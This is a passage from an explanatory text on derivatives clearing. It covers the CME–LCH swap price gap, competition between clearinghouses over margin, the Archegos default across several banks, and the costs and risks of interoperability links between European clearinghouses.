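In Patel's simplified calculations, the margin on a swap of this size would be about $3.2 million under the type of formula CME adopted and $3.6 million under LCH's type, before the extra charges that clearinghouses add in practice. The dealer would therefore post about $6.8 million even though its overall position is zero.

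If raising this money costs the dealer 0.25% a year more than the collateral earns (an invented figure), the dealer loses about $17,000 a year. On $100 million, one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) is $10,000 a year. The dealer can therefore recover its cost by charging the US bank a fixed rate 1.7 basis points higher than the one it pays the foreign investor, for example 3.017% at CME and 3.000% at LCH.

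The price gap depends on the direction of customers' trades as well as the number of clearinghouses. In the mid-2010s, dealers faced mostly buyers at CME and mostly sellers at LCH. If customers had mostly been buying at both, dealers would have raised their prices at both and no gap would have appeared. The buyers at CME included banks with mortgages and fund managers who used swaps to offset the interest-rate risk on their bonds. In June 2015, the Lincoln Daily News reported that asset managers preferred CME while dealers did more of their own trading through LCH, which left dealers with an imbalance.

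A price gap between identical contracts normally attracts traders who buy the cheap one and sell the expensive one until the prices meet. In an early version of their study of this market, Benos, Huang and colleagues (2019) explain that the gap persists here because anyone who buys at LCH and sells at CME must, like the dealers, post margin at both clearinghouses even though the two positions offset each other. The trade is worthwhile only if the gap is larger than the cost of the collateral.

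Customers have a similar reason to stay at their current clearinghouse. Most hold both bought and sold swaps, and if they moved only the trades that would get a better price elsewhere, those trades would no longer net against the rest. Regulation also keeps many of them at a local clearinghouse. Clearing abroad generally means setting up a foreign branch, which is practical only for the largest firms.

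### What the LCH data show

The final version of *The Cost of Clearing Fragmentation* (Benos, Huang and colleagues, 2022) covers January 2014 to June 2016. LCH gave the researchers records of dollar, euro and sterling swap trades that identified the parties, and of the margin dealers posted each day. The researchers also obtained the daily interest-rate curves that LCH and CME used to value swaps, and used them to calculate the price of the same dollar swap at each clearinghouse for six maturities between two and 30 years.

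The price at CME was 1.72 basis points higher on average. The gap ranged from 0.95 to 3.62 basis points from week to week and widened noticeably from June 2015.

Benos and colleagues tested several predictions of the idea that dealers' collateral costs explained the gap. One was that the gap would widen when dealers posted more margin, and it did. Each extra €1 billion of dealers' margin at LCH went with a gap about 0.14 basis points wider. Dealers' total margin there varied between €7.1 billion and €13.8 billion, so on this estimate changes in margin could account for about a third of the gap's range.

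The gap should also narrow when more customers can choose the better price. Benos and colleagues could not directly observe how many could, so they used the share of dealers' trades with other banks, since all the banks in their data had access to both clearinghouses. When this share rose by ten percentage points, the gap was about 0.2 basis points narrower. Both relationships were stronger for long-dated swaps, which need more margin because their value is more sensitive to interest rates.

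When a dealer bank raises money to post as margin, its existing senior lenders become safer at its shareholders' expense. This effect is larger for a riskier bank, so its shareholders should want more compensation. In a comparison of individual dealers, those with riskier credit, judged by market prices, did trade at wider gaps.

Dealers' behaviour fits the explanation too. Two dealers with opposite imbalances can shrink both by trading with each other in one direction at CME and in the other at LCH, which leaves their overall positions unchanged. Benos and colleagues found that these "switch trades" increased after margin rose, and that the gap narrowed after switch trades increased. Switch trades cannot remove the whole problem, because they only move positions between dealers. If customers as a group have bought at CME and sold at LCH, dealers as a group must still hold the opposite position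 at each clearinghouse.

The estimated effect of margin on the gap loses statistical significance when the regression also includes banks' general funding costs, perhaps because margin and funding costs tend to move together. More seriously, the researchers had no data on margin or trades at CME. They relied on anecdotal evidence that dealers' positions there ran in the opposite direction, and they could not rule out that differences between the two clearinghouses' margin formulas contributed to the gap.

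The difference in clearing fees is too small to explain the price gap between CME and LCH. On a five-year swap of $10 million, CME's fees were lower than LCH's by less than $60 over the life of the contract, while a price gap of 1.68 basis points is worth about $8,400.

### Who pays the $80 million a day

Benos and colleagues estimate that the gap costs customers who sell swaps at LCH about $80 million a day. During the study, these customers sold an average of $48 billion of dollar swaps a day, with an average maturity of 9.7 years. Multiplying these figures by the gap gives

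0.00017 × $48 billion × 9.7 ≈ $79 million.

Each day's sales therefore bring in $79 million less, spread over almost ten years, than they would have at CME's price. The calculation does not discount later payments, and it assumes that all the sellers could have moved to CME without lowering the price there. So much selling would probably have closed the price gap long before they had all moved. With a single clearinghouse, the price would presumably settle between the two, so sellers would gain less than the full difference.

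The $80 million is also not a net loss to customers, because most of it passes from some customers to others, with dealers in the middle. The low price at LCH hurts customers who sell there and helps those who buy. The high price at CME hurts buyers, including US banks hedging mortgages, and helps sellers. Using only customers' net selling at LCH, Benos and colleagues estimate a cost of about $3 million a day.

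The smaller figure better estimates the compensation dealers collect at LCH. At $80 million a day, the cost would be about $20 billion a year, more than all the margin the dealers had there, and holding collateral for a year cannot cost more than the collateral itself. The $80 million is better understood as a measure of how far the split distorted the prices sellers received.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

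Accounts of the gap's early size differ, but they agree that it grew in 2015. Patel puts it at only about 0.15 basis points for 30-year swaps before May 2015, well below the averages that Benos and colleagues calculated for 2014. That May, the gap on ten-year swaps reached 2 basis points, according to Risk.net's *CCP basis driving CME clients to LCH, traders say*. By the time the article was published, customers' positions at LCH had more than doubled since April, while those at CME had halved. The ten-year gap peaked at around 3.5 basis points in mid-2018.

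The gap almost disappeared in 2019. Another Risk.net article, *CME-LCH basis collapses amid rates downturn*, reports that after a cut in US interest rates, investors began selling large amounts of swaps at CME, and the gap briefly turned negative. Brexit and an increase in LCH's margin may also have played a part. Still, this is what the collateral explanation predicts. The market was as divided as before, but selling by customers at CME reduced the dealers' imbalance.

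Patel reports that between March 2025 and March 2026 the gap on ten-year swaps ranged from about 0.4 to 1.15 basis points. On 31 March 2026 it was 0.85 basis points, or $8,500 a year on a $100 million swap. That gap is about half the average in the study by Benos and colleagues, although their average combined six maturities.

In June 2025, CME's head of interest-rate products, Agha Mirza, told the trade publication FOW (2025) that the gap on shorter swaps, of two and five years, was very close to zero. CME has an interest in saying so, but market data also suggest that the gap has become steadier. *Fixed-income cross-margin opportunities* (Bruel, 2025), a study by the research firm Coalition Greenwich that CME hosts on its website, shows that the seven-year gap stayed fairly flat through the turmoil over US tariffs in April 2025.

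CME now clears a much smaller share of the market. Benos and colleagues put LCH's share of dollar swap volume at about 55% and CME's at 45%. By 2025 LCH had 97.4%, according to ClarusFT's *2025 CCP Volumes and Share in IRD*. ClarusFT's *Q1 2026 cleared rates swap volumes and CCP share* puts CME's share of the main type of dollar swap at 4.3% in the first quarter of 2026, a slight recovery. These figures include trades between dealers. The shift was less extreme among customers. Patel finds LCH held just over 80% of their outstanding dollar swaps by 2024.

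Patel attributes LCH's success to netting. LCH started with far more swaps than CME, in more currencies, so customers who joined it could post less margin, and each new customer made it more useful to the others.

Such a market may tend towards monopoly, but regulation can limit that tendency. In yen swaps, LCH and the Japan Securities Clearing Corporation split the market 60 to 40 in early 2026. US funds could not clear at the Japanese clearinghouse until September 2025, and many Japanese firms have reasons to clear in Japan.

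CME has survived partly because it offers a kind of netting that LCH's size cannot replace. When a hedge fund buys US Treasury futures and a dollar swap that largely offset each other, CME can set margin on them together because it clears both. In the first half of 2025, this reduced its customers' margin by an average of $8.2 billion a day, according to Bruel. Of 14 market participants who answered the question, 13 were willing to clear such packages at an additional clearinghouse despite the price gap. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a second clearinghouse can be useful when it brings together offsetting swaps and futures, even though dividing the swap market separates other offsetting positions.

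### Whether rivals compete by lowering margin

Margin is expensive for customers, so a clearinghouse can attract business by asking for less of it. Krahnen and Pelizzon (2016), in *“Predatory” Margins and the Regulation and Supervision of Central Counterparty Clearing Houses*, compare this with a shop that sells below cost to drive out its competitors. A larger clearinghouse can net more positions, so a firm might accept too little margin for a while to win market share. Its rivals then have to follow or lose customers. This adds risk to the whole financial system that no clearinghouse pays for.

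Krahnen and Pelizzon doubt that supervisors would stop this. Margin comes from simulations that are sensitive to their assumptions and data, so it is hard to prove that a requirement is too low. A national supervisor may also want its local clearinghouse to succeed, especially if other countries would share the cost of a failure. Inadequate margin could go unnoticed for years, because it would almost always be enough until an extreme event, when it would fall far short. They expect governments would then have to step in.

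*Hidden Illiquidity with Multiple Central Counterparties* (Glasserman, Moallemi and Yuan, 2015) describes another route to low margin. A very large position is disproportionately expensive to sell off after a default, so margin should rise faster than the size of the position. A dealer can therefore reduce its total margin by splitting the position between two clearinghouses, neither of which knows its full size. To compensate, each clearinghouse has to charge more than it would alone. In their model, these higher charges work only if the two clearinghouses agree on how expensive a sale would be. If they disagree, a race to the bottom in margin can follow.

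The main argument against expecting a race to the bottom is that clearing members might have to cover each other's losses through the default fund, so a large bank has good reason to object if its clearinghouse relaxes its standards to attract weaker firms.

This restraint has limits. Members pay for strict margin every day, whereas large defaults are rare. A bank with big one-way positions saves more from a margin cut than a bank whose trades balance. A member of both clearinghouses might argue for high standards at each and still send its trades to the cheaper one. If members expect a government rescue, they have less reason to worry about the worst cases.

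The record of LCH and CME supports part of each argument. Before CME arrived, LCH set margin to cover the worst loss in its historical data. In 2011 CME adopted a formula meant to cover losses 99.7% of the time. LCH later moved to the same percentage but based its margin on the average of the losses beyond that point, which is stricter. Patel applied all three methods to a $100 million ten-year swap:

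| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Worst loss in the data (LCH before competition) | $4.1 million |
| Average of the worst 0.3% of losses (LCH later) | $3.6 million |
| Loss exceeded 0.3% of the time (CME) | $3.2 million |

In this example, LCH's change reduces margin by about 12%, and CME's method reduces it by another 12%. Patel concludes that competition led to looser standards. But both firms stayed above the regulatory minimum, and LCH's original standard may have been stricter than necessary. LCH also won most of the market despite requiring more margin per contract, because its customers saved more through netting than CME's could save through a looser formula. This is evidence against the idea that the least cautious clearinghouse must win.

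Evidence from other markets is mixed. Krahnen and Pelizzon cite a study of futures by Abruzzo and Park, which found that differences in margin between CME and its rival ICE helped to predict later changes in margin. Each clearinghouse may have been responding to the other's prices, or it may have treated a large difference as a sign that its own estimate was wrong. Krahnen and Pelizzon admit that they have no hard evidence that competition was increasing.

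In *Is there a “race to the bottom” in central counterparties competition?*, a study published by the Dutch central bank, Zhu (2011) examined LCH.Clearnet SA, EMCF and EuroCCP, three clearinghouses that competed for European share trades. Zhu found that competition had cut fees but found no solid evidence that it had weakened risk management. This is reassuring for shares, but swap clearinghouses have more to gain by reducing margin, because margin is a much larger part of the cost of a ten-year swap than of a share trade, which settles within days.

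In a later study, *Empirical analysis of collateral at central counterparties*, Grothe, Pancost and Tompaidis (2021) used detailed records of individual transactions. They found that at some clearinghouses it was possible to predict which portfolios would lose more than their margin. Those clearinghouses were failing to charge for a risk they could have detected, although the cause may have been a poor model rather than competition. They also found that better-connected members tended to hold more margin, which is hard to reconcile with clearinghouses undercutting each other to win the most important customers.

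On balance, competition seems to push margin down, but the evidence does not show clearinghouses cutting it without limit. Minimum standards probably helped limit the cuts, since LCH and CME both had to meet the same US minimum. Krahnen and Pelizzon want a single supervisor for all competing clearinghouses in Europe, with information about members' positions at each one. This could stop rivals from cutting margin too far without forcing them to merge. It would not help the dealer with $6.8 million of margin on a net position of zero, since the two swaps would still be at different clearinghouses.

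### What customers gained from the rivalry

European share traders got lower fees. Swap customers got more choice, because American firms gained a domestic clearinghouse and LCH expanded its service for non-members. Both clearinghouses also began to offset more positions. LCH doubled the number of currencies it margins together from 14 to 28, and CME began to combine swaps with futures in 2012 and with options in 2020. LCH might have made some of these improvements anyway, because the new clearing rules brought it many more customers, but Patel considers competition over collateral costs an important reason for them.

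CME's lower fees were far smaller than the price gap between the two clearinghouses. A hedge fund that bought a swap at CME and could offset it against futures might still save money overall, but a bank that only wanted to hedge its mortgages probably would not.

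## Archegos: one client's positions spread over several banks

Splitting offsetting swaps between clearinghouses costs a dealer money, but a client whose positions all carry the same risk can benefit from spreading them over several banks, because no bank then sees its total risk. Archegos Capital Management, a New York investment firm, did this and defaulted in March 2021, costing its banks more than $10 billion.

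Each bank dealt with Archegos separately, without the novation of a clearinghouse or a default fund to share the losses. But like a clearinghouse, each bank took the other side of Archegos's contracts, set the margin, and had to sell off the positions when Archegos failed. Each also saw only its own share of Archegos's positions, as a clearinghouse does when its member also clears elsewhere.

### How Archegos built its positions

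Archegos was a family office, a firm that invests one family's wealth, and managed the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang. It had been a hedge fund until 2012, when it settled insider-trading allegations, pleaded guilty to wire fraud and returned outside investors' money.

Archegos took most of its positions through total return swaps. In these contracts, the bank pays the client if a stock rises, and the client pays the bank if it falls. The bank usually buys the stock as well, so it neither gains nor loses as long as the client pays. *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), by the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, gives an example in which the bank asks for 20% margin. A client with €100 million can take a position in €500 million of stock, and a 10% fall in the price costs it half its money.

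Swaps also kept the positions private. US investors had to disclose a holding of more than 5% of a company's shares, but swaps did not count towards that threshold. Archegos took similar positions at several banks. According to a regulator's complaint that ESMA cites, its shares and swaps together covered more than half the shares of five companies by the end of March 2021.

The banks bought shares to match Archegos's swaps, which probably helped push prices up. Rising prices then made Archegos richer, so it could buy more. Its net assets grew from about $1.5 billion in April 2020 to about $20 billion on 24 March 2021.

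### What each bank could see

On 23 March, Credit Suisse's positions with Archegos came to about $27 billion. Two days later, Archegos told its banks that it had $120 billion of positions, $70 billion that would gain from rising prices and $50 billion that would gain from falling ones. Credit Suisse had therefore seen less than a quarter of Archegos's positions.

Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), a law firm's inquiry for the bank's board, describes what the bank knew about Archegos's positions at other banks. Archegos had said that its portfolio at Credit Suisse was typical of its portfolio elsewhere, and that it preferred to build positions proportionally across its main banks. But it refused to answer specific questions about its holdings elsewhere. According to the report, Archegos probably deceived the bank about their extent.

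Credit Suisse also could not tell how many other banks were relying on the same money. In February, Archegos reported $6.6 billion in free cash and spare margin, which reassured the bank's credit staff. But the other banks could call on that money too, and by 25 March their margin calls had used it up. Similarly, the insurer in Acharya and Bisin's model promises the same 100 to two customers.

Regulators in the United States had little information about Archegos's positions, because family offices did not have to file the reports that hedge funds did, and banks did not yet have to report swaps on single stocks. European regulators did receive records of trades with EU banks. When ESMA analysed them, it found that Archegos's swaps with those banks had grown by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March 2021. On 26 February, five stocks made up 80% of the positions that would gain from rising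 prices. ESMA published this analysis 14 months after the default, and such records can prevent losses only if somebody adds up the positions in time.

### The default

On Monday 22 March, the media company ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding, announced that it would raise $3 billion by selling new securities. Its shares fell almost 7% that day and kept falling. On Wednesday, another large holding, Tencent Music, fell about 20%. Credit Suisse told Archegos to expect a margin call of more than $2.5 billion the next day. Archegos replied that it could not pay Credit Suisse or anyone else.

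On Thursday evening, Archegos asked its banks to hold off while it sold its positions gradually. They refused, and on Friday they began selling. Two of the stocks fell by more than 27% that day.

Over the weekend, the banks discussed sending their positions to an independent party that could coordinate the sales. They did not tell each other what they held, and their lawyers had agreed to read out a script on every call reminding everyone not to. Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs declined to take part in a joint sale, while Credit Suisse, UBS and Nomura reached an agreement of their own.

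| Bank | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | $5.5 billion |
| Nomura | $2.9 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | about $1 billion |
| UBS | $774 million |
| Mitsubishi UFJ | about $300 million |
| Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo | immaterial |

The figure for Mitsubishi UFJ comes from ESMA, and the others come from the Credit Suisse inquiry. ESMA puts UBS's loss a little higher than the inquiry does, at about $900 million.

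None of these banks could see all of Archegos's positions, yet their losses ranged from almost nothing to $5.5 billion, so poor visibility cannot fully explain the losses. ESMA notes that banks that were slower to sell lost more. Credit Suisse also held unusually little margin. On 23 March its swap margin averaged 9.4%, whereas Archegos had told a manager there that its other banks charged between 15% and 20%.

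### What Credit Suisse knew and did not act on

The Credit Suisse inquiry concluded that the risks "were not hidden". In 2019, Archegos had asked for lower margin on its swaps, arguing that another bank required less. Credit Suisse cut its standard rate from an average of about 20% to 7.5%. At the time, the swaps gained when prices fell and so offset Archegos's ordinary shareholdings at the bank. Within a year most of the swaps gained when prices rose, but Credit Suisse kept the low rate.

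The margin was also a fixed sum, so it became a smaller share of the position as the stock rose. If a client posts $7.5 million on $100 million of stock and the stock rises to $150 million, the margin falls from 7.5% of the position to 5%. By September 2020, Archegos's swap margin averaged 5.9%.

Credit Suisse had the right to demand more collateral at three days' notice. It had also negotiated the right to add a charge for positions that were large compared with a stock's daily trading volume, but it never used either right.

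Archegos repeatedly exceeded the bank's own risk limits, which gave the bank plenty of warning. In August 2020, the bank estimated that it could lose almost $530 million if Archegos defaulted, against a limit of $20 million. Staff distrusted the model behind this estimate, as well as another that the bank introduced in December 2020. Three weeks before the default, the second model put the potential loss at only about $220,000. But Archegos was also over its limit in a separate stress test almost every week from July 2020. The bank switched to a milder test for several months, and Archegos exceeded the limit in that one too.

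Information was fragmented even inside the bank. The credit team knew about Archegos's cash and net assets, but its systems showed only portfolio totals. The trading business could see individual positions but not the confidential credit information. Senior risk committees worked with data that was four to six weeks old.

Even so, two analysts recognized the danger posed by Archegos's positions at other banks. On 18 February 2021, one warned that if a large holding ran into trouble, all the banks would try to sell at once, and the other raised the same concern a day later. The first analyst's manager did not respond to the warning, and nobody mentioned it when a senior committee discussed Archegos on 8 March.

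In February, staff had also calculated that Archegos would owe $3 billion more in margin if Credit Suisse applied the rules it already used for Archegos's ordinary shareholdings. The manager asked for a gentler proposal of about $1.3 billion, which Archegos ignored. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion of spare margin that had built up as its swaps rose in value. The contract required these payments, but the bank could have demanded new margin at the same time.

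The manager had earlier objected that asking for even $1 billion was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Archegos had brought the bank about $16 million of revenue in 2020, and the bank hoped for $40 million in 2021. Using several banks therefore hid the total size of Archegos's positions and gave it somewhere else to go if one bank became strict. Rival clearinghouses may feel similar pressure to keep margin low.

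A reliable figure for Archegos's total positions would have made the analysts' warning harder to dismiss. But a bank that tolerated an estimated loss more than 25 times its limit might have tolerated that figure too. Knowing the total would probably have helped more at a bank that was already willing to enforce its limits.

### Why a partial view leads to too little margin

A clearinghouse that enforces its rules strictly can still collect too little margin if it sees only part of a position. Glasserman, Moallemi and Yuan calculate the shortfall in *Hidden Illiquidity with Multiple Central Counterparties*.

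They consider the cost of selling off a failed member's position. In the simplest version of their model, selling a position of size x moves the price by Gx, where G measures how sensitive the price is to sales. The seller loses that amount on each of the x units, so the total cost is

x × Gx = Gx².

Doubling the position quadruples the cost of selling it. If G is 0.001, selling a position of 100 costs 0.001 × 100² = 10, and a single clearinghouse would need 10 in margin to cover it.

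Suppose the member splits the position evenly between two clearinghouses. Each sees 50 and charges 0.001 × 50² = 2.5, so the member posts only 5 in total. But if the member fails, both clearinghouses have to sell at the same time, and their combined sale of 100 moves the price by 0.1. Each loses 0.1 × 50 = 5, twice what it collected, and the sale still costs 10 in total. With four clearinghouses, the member would post only 2.5 in total against the same cost.

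If margin rose only in proportion to size, splitting a position would not reduce the total margin. Glasserman and colleagues point out that nearly all the major derivatives dealers belonged to the major swap clearinghouses, so they were well placed to split their positions. Dealers also clear trades for customers, which limits how freely they can split positions.

### The correction, and why it can fail

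If both clearinghouses know that the member has split its position evenly, each can set its charge per unit as if the part it clears were twice as large. The charge on 50 units is then 50 × 0.001 × 100 = 5, and the two clearinghouses together collect the full 10. With an even split across K clearinghouses, each has to set its charge per unit as if its part were K times as large.

The split doesn't have to be even. Suppose the first clearinghouse charges F₁x₁² for a position of x₁ and the second charges F₂x₂² for a position of x₂. A member that wants to post as little as possible will move units between them until one more unit would cost the same at either, which happens when

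F₁x₁ = F₂x₂.

Each clearinghouse wants enough margin to cover its share of the cost of selling the whole position, x. If the first believes the price sensitivity is G₁, it needs F₁x₁² = x₁ × G₁x, or F₁x₁ = G₁x. The second needs F₂x₂ = G₂x. But the member's choice makes F₁x₁ and F₂x₂ equal, so no choice of F₁ and F₂ can satisfy both clearinghouses unless they agree about the cost of a sale (G₁ = G₂).

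If they agree on a value G, many pairs of charges work, as long as

1/F₁ + 1/F₂ = 1/G.

For example, with G at 0.001, the first clearinghouse could set F₁ at 0.004 and the second could set F₂ at about 0.00133. The member would place 25 units at the first, posting 2.5, and 75 units at the second, posting 7.5. The stricter clearinghouse gets less business, but both cover their costs.

Suppose the first clearinghouse puts the price sensitivity at 0.001 and the second puts it at 0.0008. Glasserman and colleagues describe what happens if each starts from its own estimate and keeps adjusting its charge to cover the cost it expects. With these numbers, the first clearinghouse starts with 44% of the position. It has to charge more to allow for the part it can't see, but this drives more of the position away. After ten rounds it has about 8%, and after 20 less than 1%.

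The second clearinghouse now has almost the whole position and about 8 in margin. That is enough if its own estimate is right, but the sale will cost 10 if the first clearinghouse's estimate is right. The paper calls this a race to the bottom, because the lower estimate sets the margin for the whole market. The race removes the partial-view problem, since one clearinghouse now sees almost the whole position, but it moves that position to whichever clearinghouse is more optimistic.

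Real markets need not follow this path. LCH required more margin per contract but kept most of the dollar swap market because of netting, which is not a factor in this contest. Clearinghouses also do not need to know a member's positions exactly. The correction still works on average as long as their guesses about the total are not consistently too high or too low.

That would have been difficult with Archegos. Credit Suisse held less than a quarter of the total, so it would have had to set its charges as if its positions were more than four times as large. This figure is rough, because the mix of stocks may have differed between banks, but Credit Suisse could not have calculated even that before Archegos disclosed the total on 25 March.

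Glasserman and colleagues suggest that a clearinghouse could assume the worst about a member's positions elsewhere and offer lower margin to members that disclose them. Under such a rule, Archegos would have had to post more margin for refusing to answer questions. Members could also commit in advance to prices at which they would take over a failed member's positions, which would help clearinghouses agree on the cost of selling them.

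The authors also want clearinghouses to allow for each other's actions when they rehearse a default. *Systemic risk in markets with multiple central counterparties* gives another reason to do this. Clearinghouses share many members, so if one covers a shortfall by paying members less than they have gained, the effects can spread to other clearinghouses.

### Reporting rules since Archegos

Since 8 November 2021, the United States has required firms to report swaps on single stocks to central databases, where regulators can look for a client with similar positions at several banks. In the same period, international margin standards for swaps outside clearinghouses began to cover more firms. A standard 15% margin on stock swaps would have been twice Credit Suisse's 7.5% rate, although ESMA points out that a 15% margin still lets a client take positions worth about six times the money it puts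 up.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, also proposed a rule that would have come closer to solving the banks' problem. Rule 10B-1 would have required anyone whose swap position exceeded a threshold to disclose it promptly and publicly. The SEC proposed the rule in December 2021 and reopened it for comment in June 2023. The SEC's *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025) withdrew the proposal in June 2025 and said that any further attempt would need a new one. Without such a rule, a bank that wants to know what a client holds elsewhere still largely has to ask the client.

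## Linked clearinghouses in Europe: what the links save and what risks they add

Each of Archegos's banks held part of its position, and none could see the rest. Interoperability links reduce this problem between clearinghouses by letting a firm keep its whole position at one while trading with members of others. European clearinghouses have used links since the early 2000s, mainly for shares and government bonds. But linked clearinghouses depend on each other to pay, and two EU bodies have reached different conclusions about how much risk this adds.

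### From the Italian bond link to EMIR

Europe's first clearinghouse links covered government bonds and shares, as Cœuré noted in a 2015 speech for the European Central Bank, *The international regulatory agenda on CCP links*. LCH.Clearnet SA in Paris and Cassa di Compensazione e Garanzia (CC&G) in Italy designed one of these links in 2002 and opened it in August 2004, according to ESMA's *The extension of the scope of interoperability arrangements* (2015). The link covered Italian government bonds, so a bank that belonged only to the Italian clearinghouse could trade them with a dealer that belonged only to the French one.

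In November 2006, many European exchanges and clearinghouses signed a voluntary code of conduct for the share market. The code let each of them demand a link with any other unless there were specific concerns about risk. They sent each other many requests but opened few links, mostly to serve new trading platforms. Clearing remained divided along national lines. By 2016, LCH.Clearnet Ltd in Britain, EuroCCP in the Netherlands and SIX x-clear in Switzerland had a three-way link on several platforms.

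The European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), the EU's main law on clearing, turned the code's principle into a legal right in 2012. *Article 51 Interoperability arrangements*, published by ESMA, allows a clearinghouse to set up a link if it meets conditions on risk management, margin and regulatory approval. The trading platform must then give the clearinghouse the data it needs on fair terms. Risk is the only valid reason for a refusal, but the clearinghouse that asks for the link generally has to pay for managing the extra risk.

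ESMA found that EMIR had not led to new links. Almost all existing links were older than the law, and there may have been little commercial interest in adding more.

EMIR's rules on links also don't cover derivatives, but they don't prohibit links for clearing them. ESMA identified only one such link, between London and Oslo, for Norwegian futures and options.

### How a link differs from membership

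A trade between members of two linked clearinghouses, A and B, becomes three contracts. One of them is between A and B, so each collects margin from the other.

A could also reach B's market by joining B as an ordinary member. ESMA's *Possible systemic risk and cost implications of interoperability arrangements* (2016) explains why this would protect only B. A would post margin to B but collect none, so if B failed, A would have to cover the loss from its own resources.

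Ordinary members also pay into a clearinghouse's default fund, but European guidelines forbid linked clearinghouses to pay into each other's. A&O Shearman's *European Systemic Risk Board Publishes Report on CCP Interoperability Arrangements* (2019) explains that clearinghouse A's contribution to B's fund could be used up when one of B's members failed, which would pass the loss directly to A. The ban prevents this, but inter-hub margin then has to cover more of the potential losses.

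The guidelines, published on the Bank of England's website, also require a high degree of confidence that netting between the two clearinghouses is legally enforceable. If clearinghouse A owes clearinghouse B 500 on some trades and B owes A 480 on others, netting means B needs collateral against a debt of only 20. If a court refused to recognise the netting after A failed, B could have to pay the 480 in full and wait with other creditors for its 500.

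### What members gain

A member that can reach the whole market through one clearinghouse can offset all its trades there. It posts less margin, makes fewer payments, and needs only one technical connection and one set of legal documents.

A link can also make a member's default easier to handle, according to a January 2016 report by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. As Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB reports to the Commission on the systemic risk implications* (2016) explains, a firm that keeps its position at one clearinghouse cannot set off parallel default procedures at several. This avoids the simultaneous sales that, in the model by Glasserman and colleagues, leave clearinghouses short of margin.

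ESMA adds that clearing fees fell drastically after competition began in both trading and clearing, but have fallen little since EMIR. Links help new clearinghouses compete because a trader can use a new one without first persuading its trading partners to join it.

Links may also let members move to another clearinghouse if their own stops working. This benefit is most convincing when the failure is technical. If the clearinghouse has run out of money, the linked clearinghouses that could replace it may also have lost money on it.

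ESMA could not establish whether links save collateral overall. Members post less at their own clearinghouse, but the clearinghouses need collateral from each other and usually raise it from members. ESMA thought comparing the saving with the extra collateral would require a sophisticated model that nobody had yet developed.

### When a link lowers total exposure

Cox and colleagues had already extended Duffie and Zhu's model into a simple model of the trade-off. In their model, N firms trade two products with each other, and all positions are independent and equally risky. The two products can also be the same shares traded on two platforms.

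Without a link, every firm joins both clearinghouses, and each clearinghouse handles one product. With a link, N₁ firms move all their positions to the first clearinghouse and the other N₂ move theirs to the second. The number of trades stays the same, so any change in exposure comes from netting and the link.

Cox and colleagues count what each clearinghouse would lose if a member or the other clearinghouse failed. They leave out what members would lose if a clearinghouse failed, because clearinghouses rarely post collateral to members.

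A firm's position in one product has a standard deviation of σ√(N−1). Leaving out the common factor σ/√(2π), total expected exposure without a link is

2N√(N−1).

With a link, each firm nets its two positions. The clearinghouses' exposure to their members falls to

√2 × N√(N−1).

But the clearinghouses are now exposed to each other. There are N₁N₂ pairs of firms on opposite sides of the link, each with positions in two products. All of these combine into one net position between the clearinghouses, which gives each an expected exposure of √(2N₁N₂) to the other. The two together come to

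2√(2N₁N₂).

Adding the exposures with a link and dividing by the exposure without one gives the ratio

R = (1/√2) × [1 + 2√(N₁N₂) / (N√(N−1))].

A link lowers total exposure if R is less than 1. A single clearinghouse for both products would give an R of 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the fraction in the brackets is the increase due to exposure between the hubs.

In 2011, SIX x-clear had 71 members and LCH.Clearnet Ltd had 159. With these numbers, a link would reduce exposure by 25%, while a single clearinghouse would reduce it by 29%. In the model, a link reduces exposure whenever either clearinghouse has more than four members, and the smallest of the 35 clearinghouses with published membership figures for 2011 had five.

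The inter-hub exposure is small in this example because the link carries trades between 11,289 (71 × 159) pairs of firms, and independent positions mostly cancel. They would cancel much less if one clearinghouse's members were mostly buyers and the other's mostly sellers. Customers in dollar swaps split roughly this way between CME and LCH in the mid-2010s, so a link between those two might have carried a large one-way position.

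Cox and colleagues tested a version in which one price movement affects all participants at once. R was substantially higher than the formula predicts, but still below 1. If a firm's positions in the two products always gain or lose together, there is nothing to net and a link only adds exposure.

The result also depends on who belonged to which clearinghouse before the link. Anderson, Dion and Pérez Saiz model a small domestic clearinghouse that links to a large foreign one, and assume that foreign firms had never joined the domestic one. Those firms therefore have no positions split between the two clearinghouses for the link to combine, and the link can raise total exposure. Cox and colleagues reply that in many small countries, including Australia, large international banks already belong to the domestic clearinghouse.

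### Firms that keep both memberships

These savings assume that every firm gives up its second membership once the link opens. Many do not. ESMA collected membership figures for two linked arrangements:

| | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members of one clearinghouse | 45 | 55 |
| Members of the other | 38 | 66 |
| Members of both | 17 | 11 |

Cox and colleagues have a formula for mixed memberships, where firms that belong to both clearinghouses still clear each product separately. With ESMA's figures, it gives an R of 0.87 for the first arrangement and 0.80 for the second. If every firm had kept just one membership, R would have been about 0.79 and 0.77.

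The true savings are probably smaller, because the formula treats all firms as equal in size, while firms with two memberships tend to be large. In one arrangement, these firms made up about 25% of members but 50% when ESMA weighted members by default fund contributions. Cox and colleagues explain that some banks keep both memberships because their clients prefer particular clearinghouses. ESMA suggests that direct membership may have benefits that a link cannot replace, or that firms had not yet made full use of the links.

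If most firms keep both memberships, a link can slightly raise total exposure. Those firms gain no netting, and the few that move to one clearinghouse must send many of their trades across the link. If no firm changes its memberships, the link carries no trades and R is exactly 1.

### Four linked clearinghouses

Cox and colleagues also apply the model to the four clearinghouses that served many European share markets in the early 2010s: LCH.Clearnet Ltd, EuroCCP, SIX x-clear and EMCF. They assume 105 firms, divided equally. The table also includes a single clearinghouse, using the √C result from Duffie and Zhu's model.

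| Arrangement | Total exposure compared with no links |
|---|---|
| Four clearinghouses without links | 1.00 |
| Four with links, where each pair nets separately | 0.65 |
| Four with links and a clearinghouse for the clearinghouses | 0.58 |
| One clearinghouse | 0.50 |

The paper reports 0.54 for the third arrangement, but its formula gives 0.58. Either way, links achieve most of the reduction a single clearinghouse would. A clearinghouse for clearinghouses, which could clear the circle of debts between hubs, would achieve some of the rest. As before, multiple memberships would make the reduction smaller.

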